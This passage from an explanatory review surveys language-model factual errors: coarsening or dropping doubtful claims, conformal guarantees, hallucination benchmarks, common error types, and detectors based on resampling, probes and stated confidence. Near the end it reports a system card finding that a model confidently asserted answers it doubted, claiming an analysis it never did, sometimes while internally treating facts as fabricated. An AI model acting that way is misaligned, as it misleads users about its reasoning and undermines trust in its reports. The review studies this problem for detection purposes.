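| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Much of the gain comes from removing detail. When the researchers cut all of Ministral's dates to the year, its accuracy rose from 38% to 75%, because many of its wrong dates had the right year. Fine-tuning did better than removing detail for the three smaller models, though the difference was negligible for LFM's dates.

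Gemma, the largest of the four models, would have done better on dates if it had always given the year. Fine-tuning also led it to answer questions on other subjects, such as authors and spouses, that it had previously declined. In an automatic comparison, the original Gemma's answer was rated better in 1,103 cases, and in 916 of these the fine-tuned version had answered wrongly where the original had abstained. On places, Gemma did best without fine-tuning, with only an instruction to give a broader answer when unsure of the details. It scored 33.0 points this way, but the same instruction barely helped LFM and Qwen and made Ministral worse.

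The result for places also depends on the penalty for errors. With no penalty, all four fine-tuned models score lower on places than the original models, because they lose more by giving up correct detail than they gain.

The samples can all agree on a value that is false. The chemist Harold Urey was born on 29 April 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's answers put his birth in 1898. Fine-tuning changed its answer from "29 January 1898" to "1898", which looks more careful but is still the wrong year.

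### Backing off claim by claim

A model may have high confidence in most of the claims in a long answer, and refusing to answer would discard them all. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits the answer after the model has written it. The system splits the draft into atomic claims, writes one coarser version of each, and scores both versions against the available evidence. If the original scores above a set threshold, it stays. If only the coarser version passes its own threshold, it replaces the original, and if neither passes, the system omits the claim. For example, when the evidence shows that an agreement was signed in Geneva but not when, the edited answer can keep Geneva and leave out the year.

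They tested this on 11,705 claims from GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 questions. To measure how much detail survived, they counted an unchanged claim as 1, a coarser one as 0.6 and an omitted one as 0.

| Method | Claims left | Share supported by the evidence | Detail kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% |
| Refuse doubtful answers entirely | 7,365 | 98.25% | 62.9% |
| Drop doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.77% | 92.5% |
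| Keep, coarsen or omit | 11,085 | 98.65% | 93.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from judging claims one at a time. Refusing whole answers loses more than a third of the detail and gives no better support than the methods that work claim by claim. Coarsening claims has a much smaller advantage over dropping them. Dropping removed 882 claims and the three-way method removed 620, so the three-way method kept 262 more. By the published percentages, about 94% of those were supported, so coarsening is still worthwhile.

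When the team used fixed thresholds instead of adjusting them to the data, support was higher, at 99.3%, but the system kept only 86.3% of the detail.

Goren and colleagues found a larger advantage for making claims less specific. Their method, selective abstraction, needs no outside evidence. The model writes progressively less specific versions of each doubtful claim and states its confidence in each, and the system keeps the most specific version whose confidence passes the threshold. Their example is an advertisement from February 2023 in which Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had taken such pictures almost two decades earlier, but the less specific claim that the Webb telescope has taken pictures of such planets would have been true.

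Goren and colleagues measure how much detail is left by counting how many people or things a description fits. Wikidata, a public database, listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. On a scale from 0, for a description that fits everyone, to 1, for one that fits a single person, "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28.

They compared coarsening with dropping at many thresholds, and summarised each method by the area under a curve that plots errors against detail kept. Across five models, coarsening reduced this area by an average of 20.7% on biographies and 13.2% on questions about other subjects. The largest reduction was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. These figures cover many thresholds, so they are not comparable with Huang and colleagues' percentages, which cover one. Coarsening relies on the model's own confidence, so a false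 claim stays in the text if the model gives it high confidence.

### What the guarantees assume

Some of these methods come with a statistical guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, is based on conformal prediction, which uses cases with known answers to set an error limit for new ones. In practice, their system makes a long answer less specific by dropping claims, without rewriting them.

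Someone who wants at least 80% of answers to contain no false claim can start with 50 answers that people have already checked. Each of the 50 has a lowest confidence threshold that removes all its false claims. The person sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and uses the 41st for all new answers. The threshold that a new answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of 51 positions: below all 50, between two of them, or above them all. The probability that the 41st is high enough is therefore at least 41/51, just over 80%.

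In tests with GPT-4, this raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 30% to 80%, and removed about half of the claims.

The calculation assumes that new questions come from the same mix as the checked ones, so a threshold based on biographies guarantees nothing about drug trials. The guarantee is also an average over questions. An overall rate of 80% could combine nearly perfect answers about famous people with poor ones about obscure people, and a reader with one answer can't tell which kind they have. The actual rate also depends on which answers were checked. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data at random, it varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. "Correct" means that whoever checked the answer judged it correct, and an answer also counts as correct if the system has removed every claim from it.

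In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) extended the idea to single facts, where dropping the claim would leave no answer. They sampled 100 answers to each question from a small model, Llama 3 8B, and grouped those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they added similar answers step by step, and another model wrote a claim broad enough to cover the set. For example, if the most common answer for the date of Brexit was 2020, they would add 2019 before 2016.

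A broader claim written this way may not strictly follow from the narrower one, so Jiang and colleagues used a different statistical test that doesn't require it to. They set the threshold on half the questions and checked it on the other half, where accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range. But both halves came from the same dataset, so this check met the main assumption by design.

Goren and colleagues also offer a way to choose a threshold for a target error rate. The actual error rates came close to the targets, with some variation. Huang and colleagues don't claim a full guarantee, because they used the same data to choose the best thresholds and to check that the error rate was low enough.

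### When a vaguer answer is no help

A system can avoid errors by giving almost no information. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to rewrite claims for a chosen level of confidence, and gave it the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994. At a moderate level it wrote that he was born in 1994, but at a higher level it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which is uninformative and may be false.

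Scoring rules can reward vague answers. Ellinger and Groh compared answers using a rule that ranked any correct answer above an abstention, and an abstention above any wrong answer. Generic replies such as "an author" won more often than they lost against all four models, both before and after fine-tuning. An accuracy score alone can't show whether a system has more knowledge or just gives less detail. Huang and colleagues warn that vagueness could make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommend reporting both how much detail remains and how much of it is supported.

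Readers may also misunderstand vagueness. The forum post *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* discusses rounding a forecast of 12% to "10%" or "pretty unlikely" to show that it is a guess. But some round numbers are meant exactly, so a reader can't tell whether "10%" is an approximation. Similarly, "born in 1958" could mean that the writer was unsure of the day or thought it unimportant.

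Readers seem to accept moderately coarser answers. Goren and colleagues had people and language models compare edited answers with the originals, and both generally preferred the edited ones, though the strength of the preference depended on which model had written the answers. Whether a coarser claim is good enough depends on its use. A year of birth is enough to show that someone was too young to fight in a war that ended decades earlier, but often not enough to tell apart two people with the same name.

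Some errors also can't be fixed by making the claim less precise. If the walking trial credited to M. Keller never took place, changing "37%" to "about a third" or removing the year still leaves a claim about a trial that doesn't exist. "The programme reduced readmissions" is vaguer than "the programme cut readmissions by 37%", but it makes the same causal claim and needs the same evidence. Goren and colleagues therefore advise against treating a coarser claim as verified, and recommend telling readers where a system has removed detail. Huang and colleagues suggest treating those removals as a signal to search again or ask a person to check.

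## How often details are wrong, and which ones

A language model's measured error rate depends on which questions the testers choose, whether the model can search, whether it may decline to answer, and what total the testers divide the errors by.

### A test of recall without search

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a closed-book test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each has a short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, and another model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For a question on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, the right answer is 24.8, while "25" is partly right and "28.0"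 is wrong.

In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led this test at its highest effort setting. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so subtraction gives the share of wrong answers:

> 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions

It declined the remaining 9% or got them partly right.

The leaderboard also lists a "hallucination rate", which divides the wrong answers by everything the model did not get right:

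> 12 ÷ (100 − 79) = 12 ÷ 21 ≈ 57%

The published figures are rounded, so the true value could be from about 51% to 63%. This value is different from the chance that an answer from Fable 5.2 is wrong. Leaving out partly right answers, the model gave 91 answers per 100 questions, and 12 of those (13%) were wrong.

The hallucination rate can rise as a model improves. Claude 4.1 Opus led the first version of the test in 2025, with 36% of the questions right and a net score of 4.8. By the same arithmetic, it was wrong on 31% of the questions, which gives a hallucination rate of 49%. Fable 5.2 is wrong less than half as often, but its hallucination rate is higher because there are far fewer questions it fails to get right. Fable 5.2 also took a slightly different test, version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy and so lowers most models' scores.

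Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, one of the two lowest. When it can't give the right answer, it nearly always declines or gets the answer partly right, so it gives wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Fable 5.2's share. It also gives fewer right answers than Fable 5.2. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the highest net scores, and the lowest of these is 64. Argon's net score is therefore no higher than 64, which means it answered at most about 65% of the questions correctly.

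The table compares the measures. Each leaderboard page ranks models by only one measure, so the table uses assumed shares of right answers for Argon and LFM3-1.7B to show the arithmetic. LFM3-1.7B is a very small model with a hallucination rate of 8%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |
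| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, if 60% right | 60% | 1.6% | 4% | 3% |
| LFM3-1.7B, if 5% right | 5% | 7.6% | 8% | 60% |

If the small model could correctly answer only 5% of the questions, most of the answers it gave users would be wrong despite its low hallucination rate.

The most knowledgeable model may not be the best at abstaining. For example, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had about the same amount of knowledge but declined to answer at very different rates. The net score encourages some guessing, because with a one-point penalty, any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right raises the expected score. A nine-point penalty would raise that threshold to 90%. Under that penalty, Fable 5.2's answers would score −29, and Argon's would score higher if more than about 5% of them were right.

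None of these figures measures how often models get ordinary questions wrong. Jackson and colleagues selected questions that only an expert could answer and that were difficult for current models. Search also greatly improves accuracy on short factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, reports nearly perfect scores once models can use tools.

### A test on errors that users had flagged

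OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often a new model's response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that the launch announcement gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without specifying which of the two measures it used.

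OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially likely to produce errors, so the error rates are probably much higher than in everyday use. The selection may also exaggerate the progress between models. If some of the flagged errors were Sol's own, then Sol was tested again on questions it had already got wrong. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, so the test omits mistakes such as a wrong date that nobody looked up.

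The published error rates for Astra and Sol changed on launch day, 3 September 2026. Archived copies of the announcement show 4.2% for Astra until shortly after 3 p.m. By 5.20 p.m., Astra's rate had dropped to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. Both had returned to their original values by the following evening. Sol's rate therefore went from about three times Astra's to nearly five times, then back.

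OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. A two-point drop makes little difference to a score of 80%, but it halves an error rate of 4%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also objected that the system card does not give the number of test items. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points with 500 conversations and about 0.4 points with 10,000.

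An error rate also depends on whether it counts responses or claims. If it counts responses, one wrong date makes the whole response wrong, even if every other claim is correct. If every claim had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a report with 40 claims would have a 55% chance of containing at least one error. In *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 AI-written reports on possible investments. They found 84.2% of the claims fully supported and 93.3% at least partly supported, but 14 of the 20 reports still needed a correction.

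### Do errors gather in details?

These tests cannot show whether details are wrong more often than other statements. AA-Omniscience's questions ask only for details, so there is nothing to compare them with, and OpenAI's rates don't separate errors by kind. A fair comparison needs texts in which someone has checked both the details and the other statements around them.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, using 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues had split into atomic facts. They traced each fact, true or false, back to the words that expressed it. In the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the date was right and the town was wrong, so they marked only the town as an error.

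| Kind of word | Share marked as wrong |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36.2% |
| Common nouns | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| Prepositions | 11.7% |

Errors were also more common towards the end of a sentence. Of the first six words, 9% were wrong, compared with 25% of those in the middle and 36% of the last six. This is probably because sentences in a biography tend to start with the person the user named and end with a date, a place or a title.

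The results support the idea that errors are more common in details, but less strongly than the gap between numbers and prepositions suggests. Yeh and colleagues always counted neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, which lowers the error rate for such words. Common nouns were wrong nearly as often as numbers, and many of them are details too, such as a person's job or prize. Someone who checked only the numbers in these biographies would therefore have missed many errors.

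Vague statements are also hard to mark wrong. A checker can compare a date of birth with a record, but no record contradicts the statement that a footballer "made an important contribution to the sport". Part of the difference in error rates between details and other statements may therefore come from how easily a checker can refute them.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, also analysed the data from Min and colleagues. They identified the names, numbers and dates in each atomic fact and calculated how often each type appeared in a false one. The rates were especially high for numbers and dates. This method counts every detail in a false fact, including the correct ones, so a correct year raises the rate for dates if the fact names the wrong prize. Both studies use the same collection of biographies from 2023, so their agreement is weaker evidence than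 if they had used separate data.

Evidence from other kinds of text is less direct. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, checked 800 real exchanges between users and 25 models, all from 2023. They found errors in 31.4% of the responses. The rate was highest, at 60%, both for maths and number problems and for questions about dates, times and calendars. Questions about AI came next, at 42%.

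These rates describe topics rather than claims. A response to a maths problem can be wrong because of faulty algebra, as one about the price of a bat and a ball was, rather than because of a misremembered figure. Ren and colleagues also counted as errors answers that conflicted with the user's request rather than with the facts, which made up 85 of the 251 faulty responses. Their 400 conversations cover 24 topics, an average of about 17 each, so the rate for any one topic is uncertain.

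Models do not always invent more when asked for a detail than when asked for an explanation. Jung and Gonen asked models for the date, place or meaning of things that do not exist. Llama 3.1 8B made up a date in 1.4% of cases, a place in 4.0% and a meaning in 13.8%. For Mistral 7B, the rates were 23.7%, 38.5% and 50.5%. Both models are small. It may be easier to piece together a meaning from the parts of an unfamiliar term than to find a date for it.

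Experts who know a source well also report errors of both kinds. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists judged answers about papers they had written. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, which was given passages from the papers. Without being asked, eight of the ten pointed out answers that got the main concepts right but the details wrong. In an earlier round, for example, one answer put the difference between a simulation and an experiment at up to 16%, while the paper gave a range of 1–14%.

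But all ten scientists also pointed out answers that misinterpreted a paper, and six found answers that were completely wrong. These figures count scientists, not errors, so they don't show which kind of error was more common. They probably understate citation errors. Only one scientist noticed false citation information unprompted, after seeing their own name given incorrectly. At least five others found some once they had a checklist of error types.

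### What a wrong detail looks like

The studies agree better on the form of these errors. A wrong detail is usually another value of the same kind.

Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, compared errors by language models with errors by journalists. They classified 234 corrections printed by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. Of these, 26 fixed a wrong unit or order of magnitude, such as "two tons" for 20,000 tons. Another 23 fixed a Chinese character that sounds the same as the right one, a typical typing error in Japanese. Among 620 wrong answers from language models, only one error belonged to any of these categories. Most of the models' wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones, and many of their wrong names were of the same type as the right name, such as another former prime minister in place of Shinzo Abe.

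Models made the errors in names unprompted, but the wrong numbers come from a dataset whose makers had told ChatGPT to write plausible falsehoods. The digits these numbers share with the correct ones may partly reflect that instruction. If models do make such number errors unprompted, a sense of scale may be enough to catch "two tons" but will not help much with a 37% that should be 17%.

*FactNet* (2026) tested models with questions about dates, relations, quantities and places, without trying to induce errors. On English questions, GPT-4o did worst on dates and relations, and 34.2% of its answers about dates were wrong. Of the wrong answers, 34% confused one person or thing with another of a similar name, 28% gave a different date, such as the date of death for the date of birth, and 24% gave a wrong value in the correct unit. The test covered only details, so it shows which kinds are wrong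 most often but not whether details are wrong more often than other statements. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of answers in Arabic, contains many responses with a single factual error in otherwise plausible text.

Medical codes are a useful test because a computer can check whether a code exists. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) gave hospital discharge summaries to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The models had to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list of numbered clinical concepts. When they worked from memory, between 11% and 19% of their codes did not exist. Counting each distinct code only once raises the range to between 19% and 55%, because the models seldom repeated an invented code.

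Most of the invented codes looked like real ones but had the wrong last digit, an error that a person reading the code would not notice. A formula calculates that digit from the others, as in a credit card number, so that software can detect typing errors.

How often a concept appears in discharge summaries was barely correlated with how often the models invented a code for it (−0.04). Some of the worst results were for abbreviations of routine blood measurements, such as MCV. This does not necessarily conflict with the idea that models make more errors on rare facts, since doctors often write "MCV" but rarely write its SNOMED number beside it, so the link between the two may well be rare in the training data. The models did slightly worse on more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09.

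Checking that a code exists finds only some of the errors. When the researchers told Opus 4.6 which phrases to code, 14% of its codes did not exist, 45% matched the reference, and 41% were real codes for a different concept. The 41% is probably too high, because the researchers work for a company that sells a competing product, and that company's software supplied many of the reference codes. The 14% does not depend on the reference.

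Letting the models choose from a list of five candidates almost eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each. But the models also chose the wrong code more often. For Opus, the share of assigned codes that were right (precision) fell from 68% to 20%.

### When the model has the source

The errors are somewhat different when models write from documents or data that users supply. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined numbers in papers by AI research agents, systems that run experiments and write up the results. Of the numbers that did not match the right result, an estimated 81% were real values from the wrong place. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was compared with. A checker who only searched the results for "0.9992" would have found it and might have accepted the claim. Another paper gave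 1.57 as a ratio, but it was recorded as a time in seconds. Deciding where a number came from is not easy, and when 20 claims were relabelled blind, only 75% of the new labels matched the originals.

Nearly all the numbers can be right when the data is handled more carefully. For *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), two people audited five AI-written papers. Two came from Nguyen and Bagci's own system, which recalculates every number from the raw results, and three from a single Claude Code agent without those checks. Both sets had few wrong numbers. The remaining error in both was drawing conclusions broader than the study supported, such as a claim about "linear classifiers" from an experiment that tested only one kind, logistic regression. Five papers are a very small sample, and some of the studies were deliberately simple, so the result may not hold for more complicated data.

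Reviewers made 29 corrections to the investment reports in *DealsFlow*. Twelve toned down claims that were overstated or only partly supported, eight removed or replaced unsupported claims, six added important points the reports had left out, and three repaired citations. A reader who compares only names and figures with the sources will miss many of the problems in reports like these, because an overstated claim can contain the right name and figure.

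## Detecting doubtful details without consulting a source

A wrong date usually looks as plausible as the right one, but a checker may find signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote it without looking anything up. The model may give a different date when asked again, or state low confidence if asked. Its internal activity may also look different while it writes an invented name. These signs indicate how firmly the model produces a detail, which is only indirect evidence of whether the detail is true.

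### Asking again and comparing the answers

A model gives "footballer" a high probability after the words "Lionel Messi is a", because Messi appears so often in its training text. Many occupations are about equally likely after "John Smith is a", so the choice is close to random and may change if the model is asked again. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used this difference to build *SelfCheckGPT*, an early detector that needs only the model's text.

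In one study, GPT-3 wrote encyclopedia-style passages on 238 subjects, then 20 more on each subject, sampled with more randomness. For each sentence in the original passage, a model answered whether each of the 20 samples supported it. "Yes" counted as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score was the average. A sentence with 15 "no" answers and 5 "yes" answers would score 0.75.

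The method found false sentences better than methods based on the probabilities of GPT-3's words, but checking a passage of eight sentences takes 160 comparisons. It also scores whole sentences, so it doesn't show which detail is doubtful, and a true but minor fact can score badly because the other passages left it out.

Farquhar and colleagues avoid this last problem by asking about each claim directly. Their system splits a biography into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions. It then measures how much the answers differ in meaning, a quantity they call semantic entropy. For a single question, the calculation has three steps:

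1. Sample several answers, for example ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group:

> entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when M. Keller's invented walking trial was published. Six answers are 2019, two are 2018, one is 2017 and one is 2021. The entropy is

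> −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 1.09

| Ten sampled years | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 2019 every time | 0 |
| 2019 five times, 2018 five times | 0.69 |
| 2019 six times, 2018 twice, 2017 once, 2021 once | 1.09 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |

This version counts answers, so it needs only their text. The full version, which weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, performed about equally well.

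The grouping can go wrong when dates differ in precision. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and wrongly reported doubt. If three of the six "2019" answers about the Keller trial had been "March 2019", the entropy would have risen from 1.09 to 1.50 with no more disagreement about the year. Asking for the year alone prevents this. Samples that agree on the year but not the day can also justify giving only the year.

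Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, so the wrong answer looked more certain than the right one in about one pair in five. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.69.

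Later methods try to reduce the computation needed for the comparison or make it more sensitive. *SelfCheck-Eval* includes a module that counts how often each word of a response occurs across the samples, so that unusual words stand out. The module pools words with very similar meanings, which could hide an error if it treated neighbouring years as similar. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that entropy is too limited a measure in some cases. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) keeps semantic entropy but fine-tunes the model to give more varied answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from the model's internal activity.

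### Reading the model's internal activity

A model computes thousands of numbers for each piece of text it reads or writes, and uses them to predict what comes next. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise a property of the text from those numbers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them.

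To get texts with the wrong details marked, the researchers first asked models for long answers with as many specific details as possible. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the details, search the web for each one, and label each span of text "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". They treated the last two labels alike, so a true detail counted as a hallucination if the search could not confirm it.

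A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. These labelling mistakes affect both the probes' training and the scores below.

The simplest probe multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model, called LoRA adapters. In both versions, a detail's score is the highest score of any piece within it, because only part of the detail may be wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002".

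The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Text | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on many subjects | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The medical questions came from a collection that the researchers had not used in training. The trivia test was easier than ordinary use, because it left out questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. The researchers had to adapt semantic entropy for long answers by cutting the text off just before each detail and sampling ten continuations. These continuations can differ for reasons unrelated to the detail, which may explain part of the gap.

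The stronger probe caught 72% of the wrong details in the long answers on many subjects, and semantic entropy caught 39%, when each was set to wrongly flag 10% of the correct details. If 20 of 100 details were wrong, the probe would catch about 14 of them and also flag 8 correct ones.

A probe can also stop a model mid-answer and replace the answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, this cut Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers from about 55% of all questions to 9%, but also cut its right answers from 21% to 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider that loss too great for practical use.

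The probes transferred well between models. A probe trained on one model usually scored within 0.02–0.04 as well on another model's text as on text from its own. An open model with a probe can therefore screen text from a closed one. The probes transferred less evenly between kinds of text. Those trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

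The labelling system picked out dates, people and organisations most often. The prompts had asked for names and dates, and the labelling instructions listed all three types among the things to verify, so these details weren't necessarily wrong most often. The probes worked about equally well on all the common types of detail.

False relations between real things are harder to locate. One span in the data is "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy is real, but the person may not have been elected that year, or at all. Another span attributes a treaty's failure in the US Senate to Senator Henry Jackson's opposition. That explanation could be false even though every name in it is real. The labelling system sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases, but the method mainly targets single details, so it is less suited to causal claims.

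*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses two probes, one to find where a detail begins and ends and another to predict whether it is a hallucination.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest check is to ask the model for a confidence figure. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give a probability for each answer. Some questions were about facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

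They used the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% gives an average of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103 each. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, and nearly all of its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

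ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its score matches that of Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places, so the better evidence that accuracy and calibration differ is the group of reasonably accurate models that did worse than the random baseline.

Small models give even less useful confidence figures. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. The probabilities they assign to the words they write distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better.

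Even good calibration may not help a reader judge a particular answer. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't show which answers to doubt. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats a stated confidence figure as one noisy observation. It also points out that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes.

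Asking a model to review its own long answer works poorly. Obeso and colleagues showed models sentences from their own answers and asked whether each contained a hallucination. AUROC was 0.81–0.89 for short trivia answers but 0.58–0.68 for sentences from long answers, and training the models for the task barely helped.

A model may also express doubt in its reasoning and leave it out of the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes an automated review of about 1.5 million episodes from the model's training. The review found a "surprising number" of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In one case, a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a cube, the model settled on B in its reasoning as the typical answer to such puzzles. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals on the cube's faces consistent, although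 it had not done the analysis to establish this.

Most of these cases involved mathematics, and Anthropic gives no rate, so they don't show how often the same thing happens with a date or a name. People who tried the model before release reported that it made overconfident claims, sometimes based on made-up data, and often withdrew those claims later.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In some transcripts, the descriptions indicated that the model represented a fact as fabricated while writing it. Anthropic had selected these transcripts because they looked concerning, and most came from an earlier version of the model. They still suggest that internal activity can reveal doubt that is missing from the answer.

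### Which signs an ordinary user can check

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, sort detectors by the access they need.

| Sign | What it requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between repeated answers | The text of the answers | Anyone |
| Stated confidence | The text of the answer | Anyone |
| Probabilities of the words, including full semantic entropy | Probabilities from the model | Programmers, if the developer supplies them |
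| Probes | The model's internal activity | The developer, or anyone able to run an open model |

Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. More access to the model raised the best achievable performance but did not reliably improve results. Stated confidence varied especially strongly between settings.

Someone using an ordinary chatbot can check a detail by asking the same question several times, each time in a new conversation. Within one conversation, the model predicts each answer from text that includes its earlier answers, so it may repeat the detail for that reason. The question should also leave the detail out. "When was the trial published?" is a better test than "Was the trial published in 2019?" If the chatbot searches the web, repeated answers may agree only because they draw on the same page.

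If a chatbot gives three different years when asked the same question five times, there is strong reason to look the year up. Getting the same year all five times is weaker evidence that it is correct, because users usually can't see how much randomness the chatbot's settings allow.

### Errors that a model repeats with confidence

All 20 of Gemma's sampled answers about Harold Urey's birth gave the same wrong year, so the entropy of those years is zero. A model that firmly learned a falsehood in training can repeat it as consistently as a fact. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not detect such errors.

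*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. In its tests, as Qwen and Llama models grew larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

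The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, since these are the errors on which all the samples agree. It can even score below 0.5, because the samples vary for some right answers. The drop for the other two single-model methods is more informative, because it shows that self-consistent errors also look more like right answers than other errors do, both in the model's internal activity and in its judgment of its own work.

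*HACK* (2025) found that when models gave wrong answers to questions they were able to answer correctly, 9–43% of those wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. Many right answers came with low certainty. Signs of uncertainty are therefore more useful for choosing which claims to check first than for deciding that a claim needs no check.

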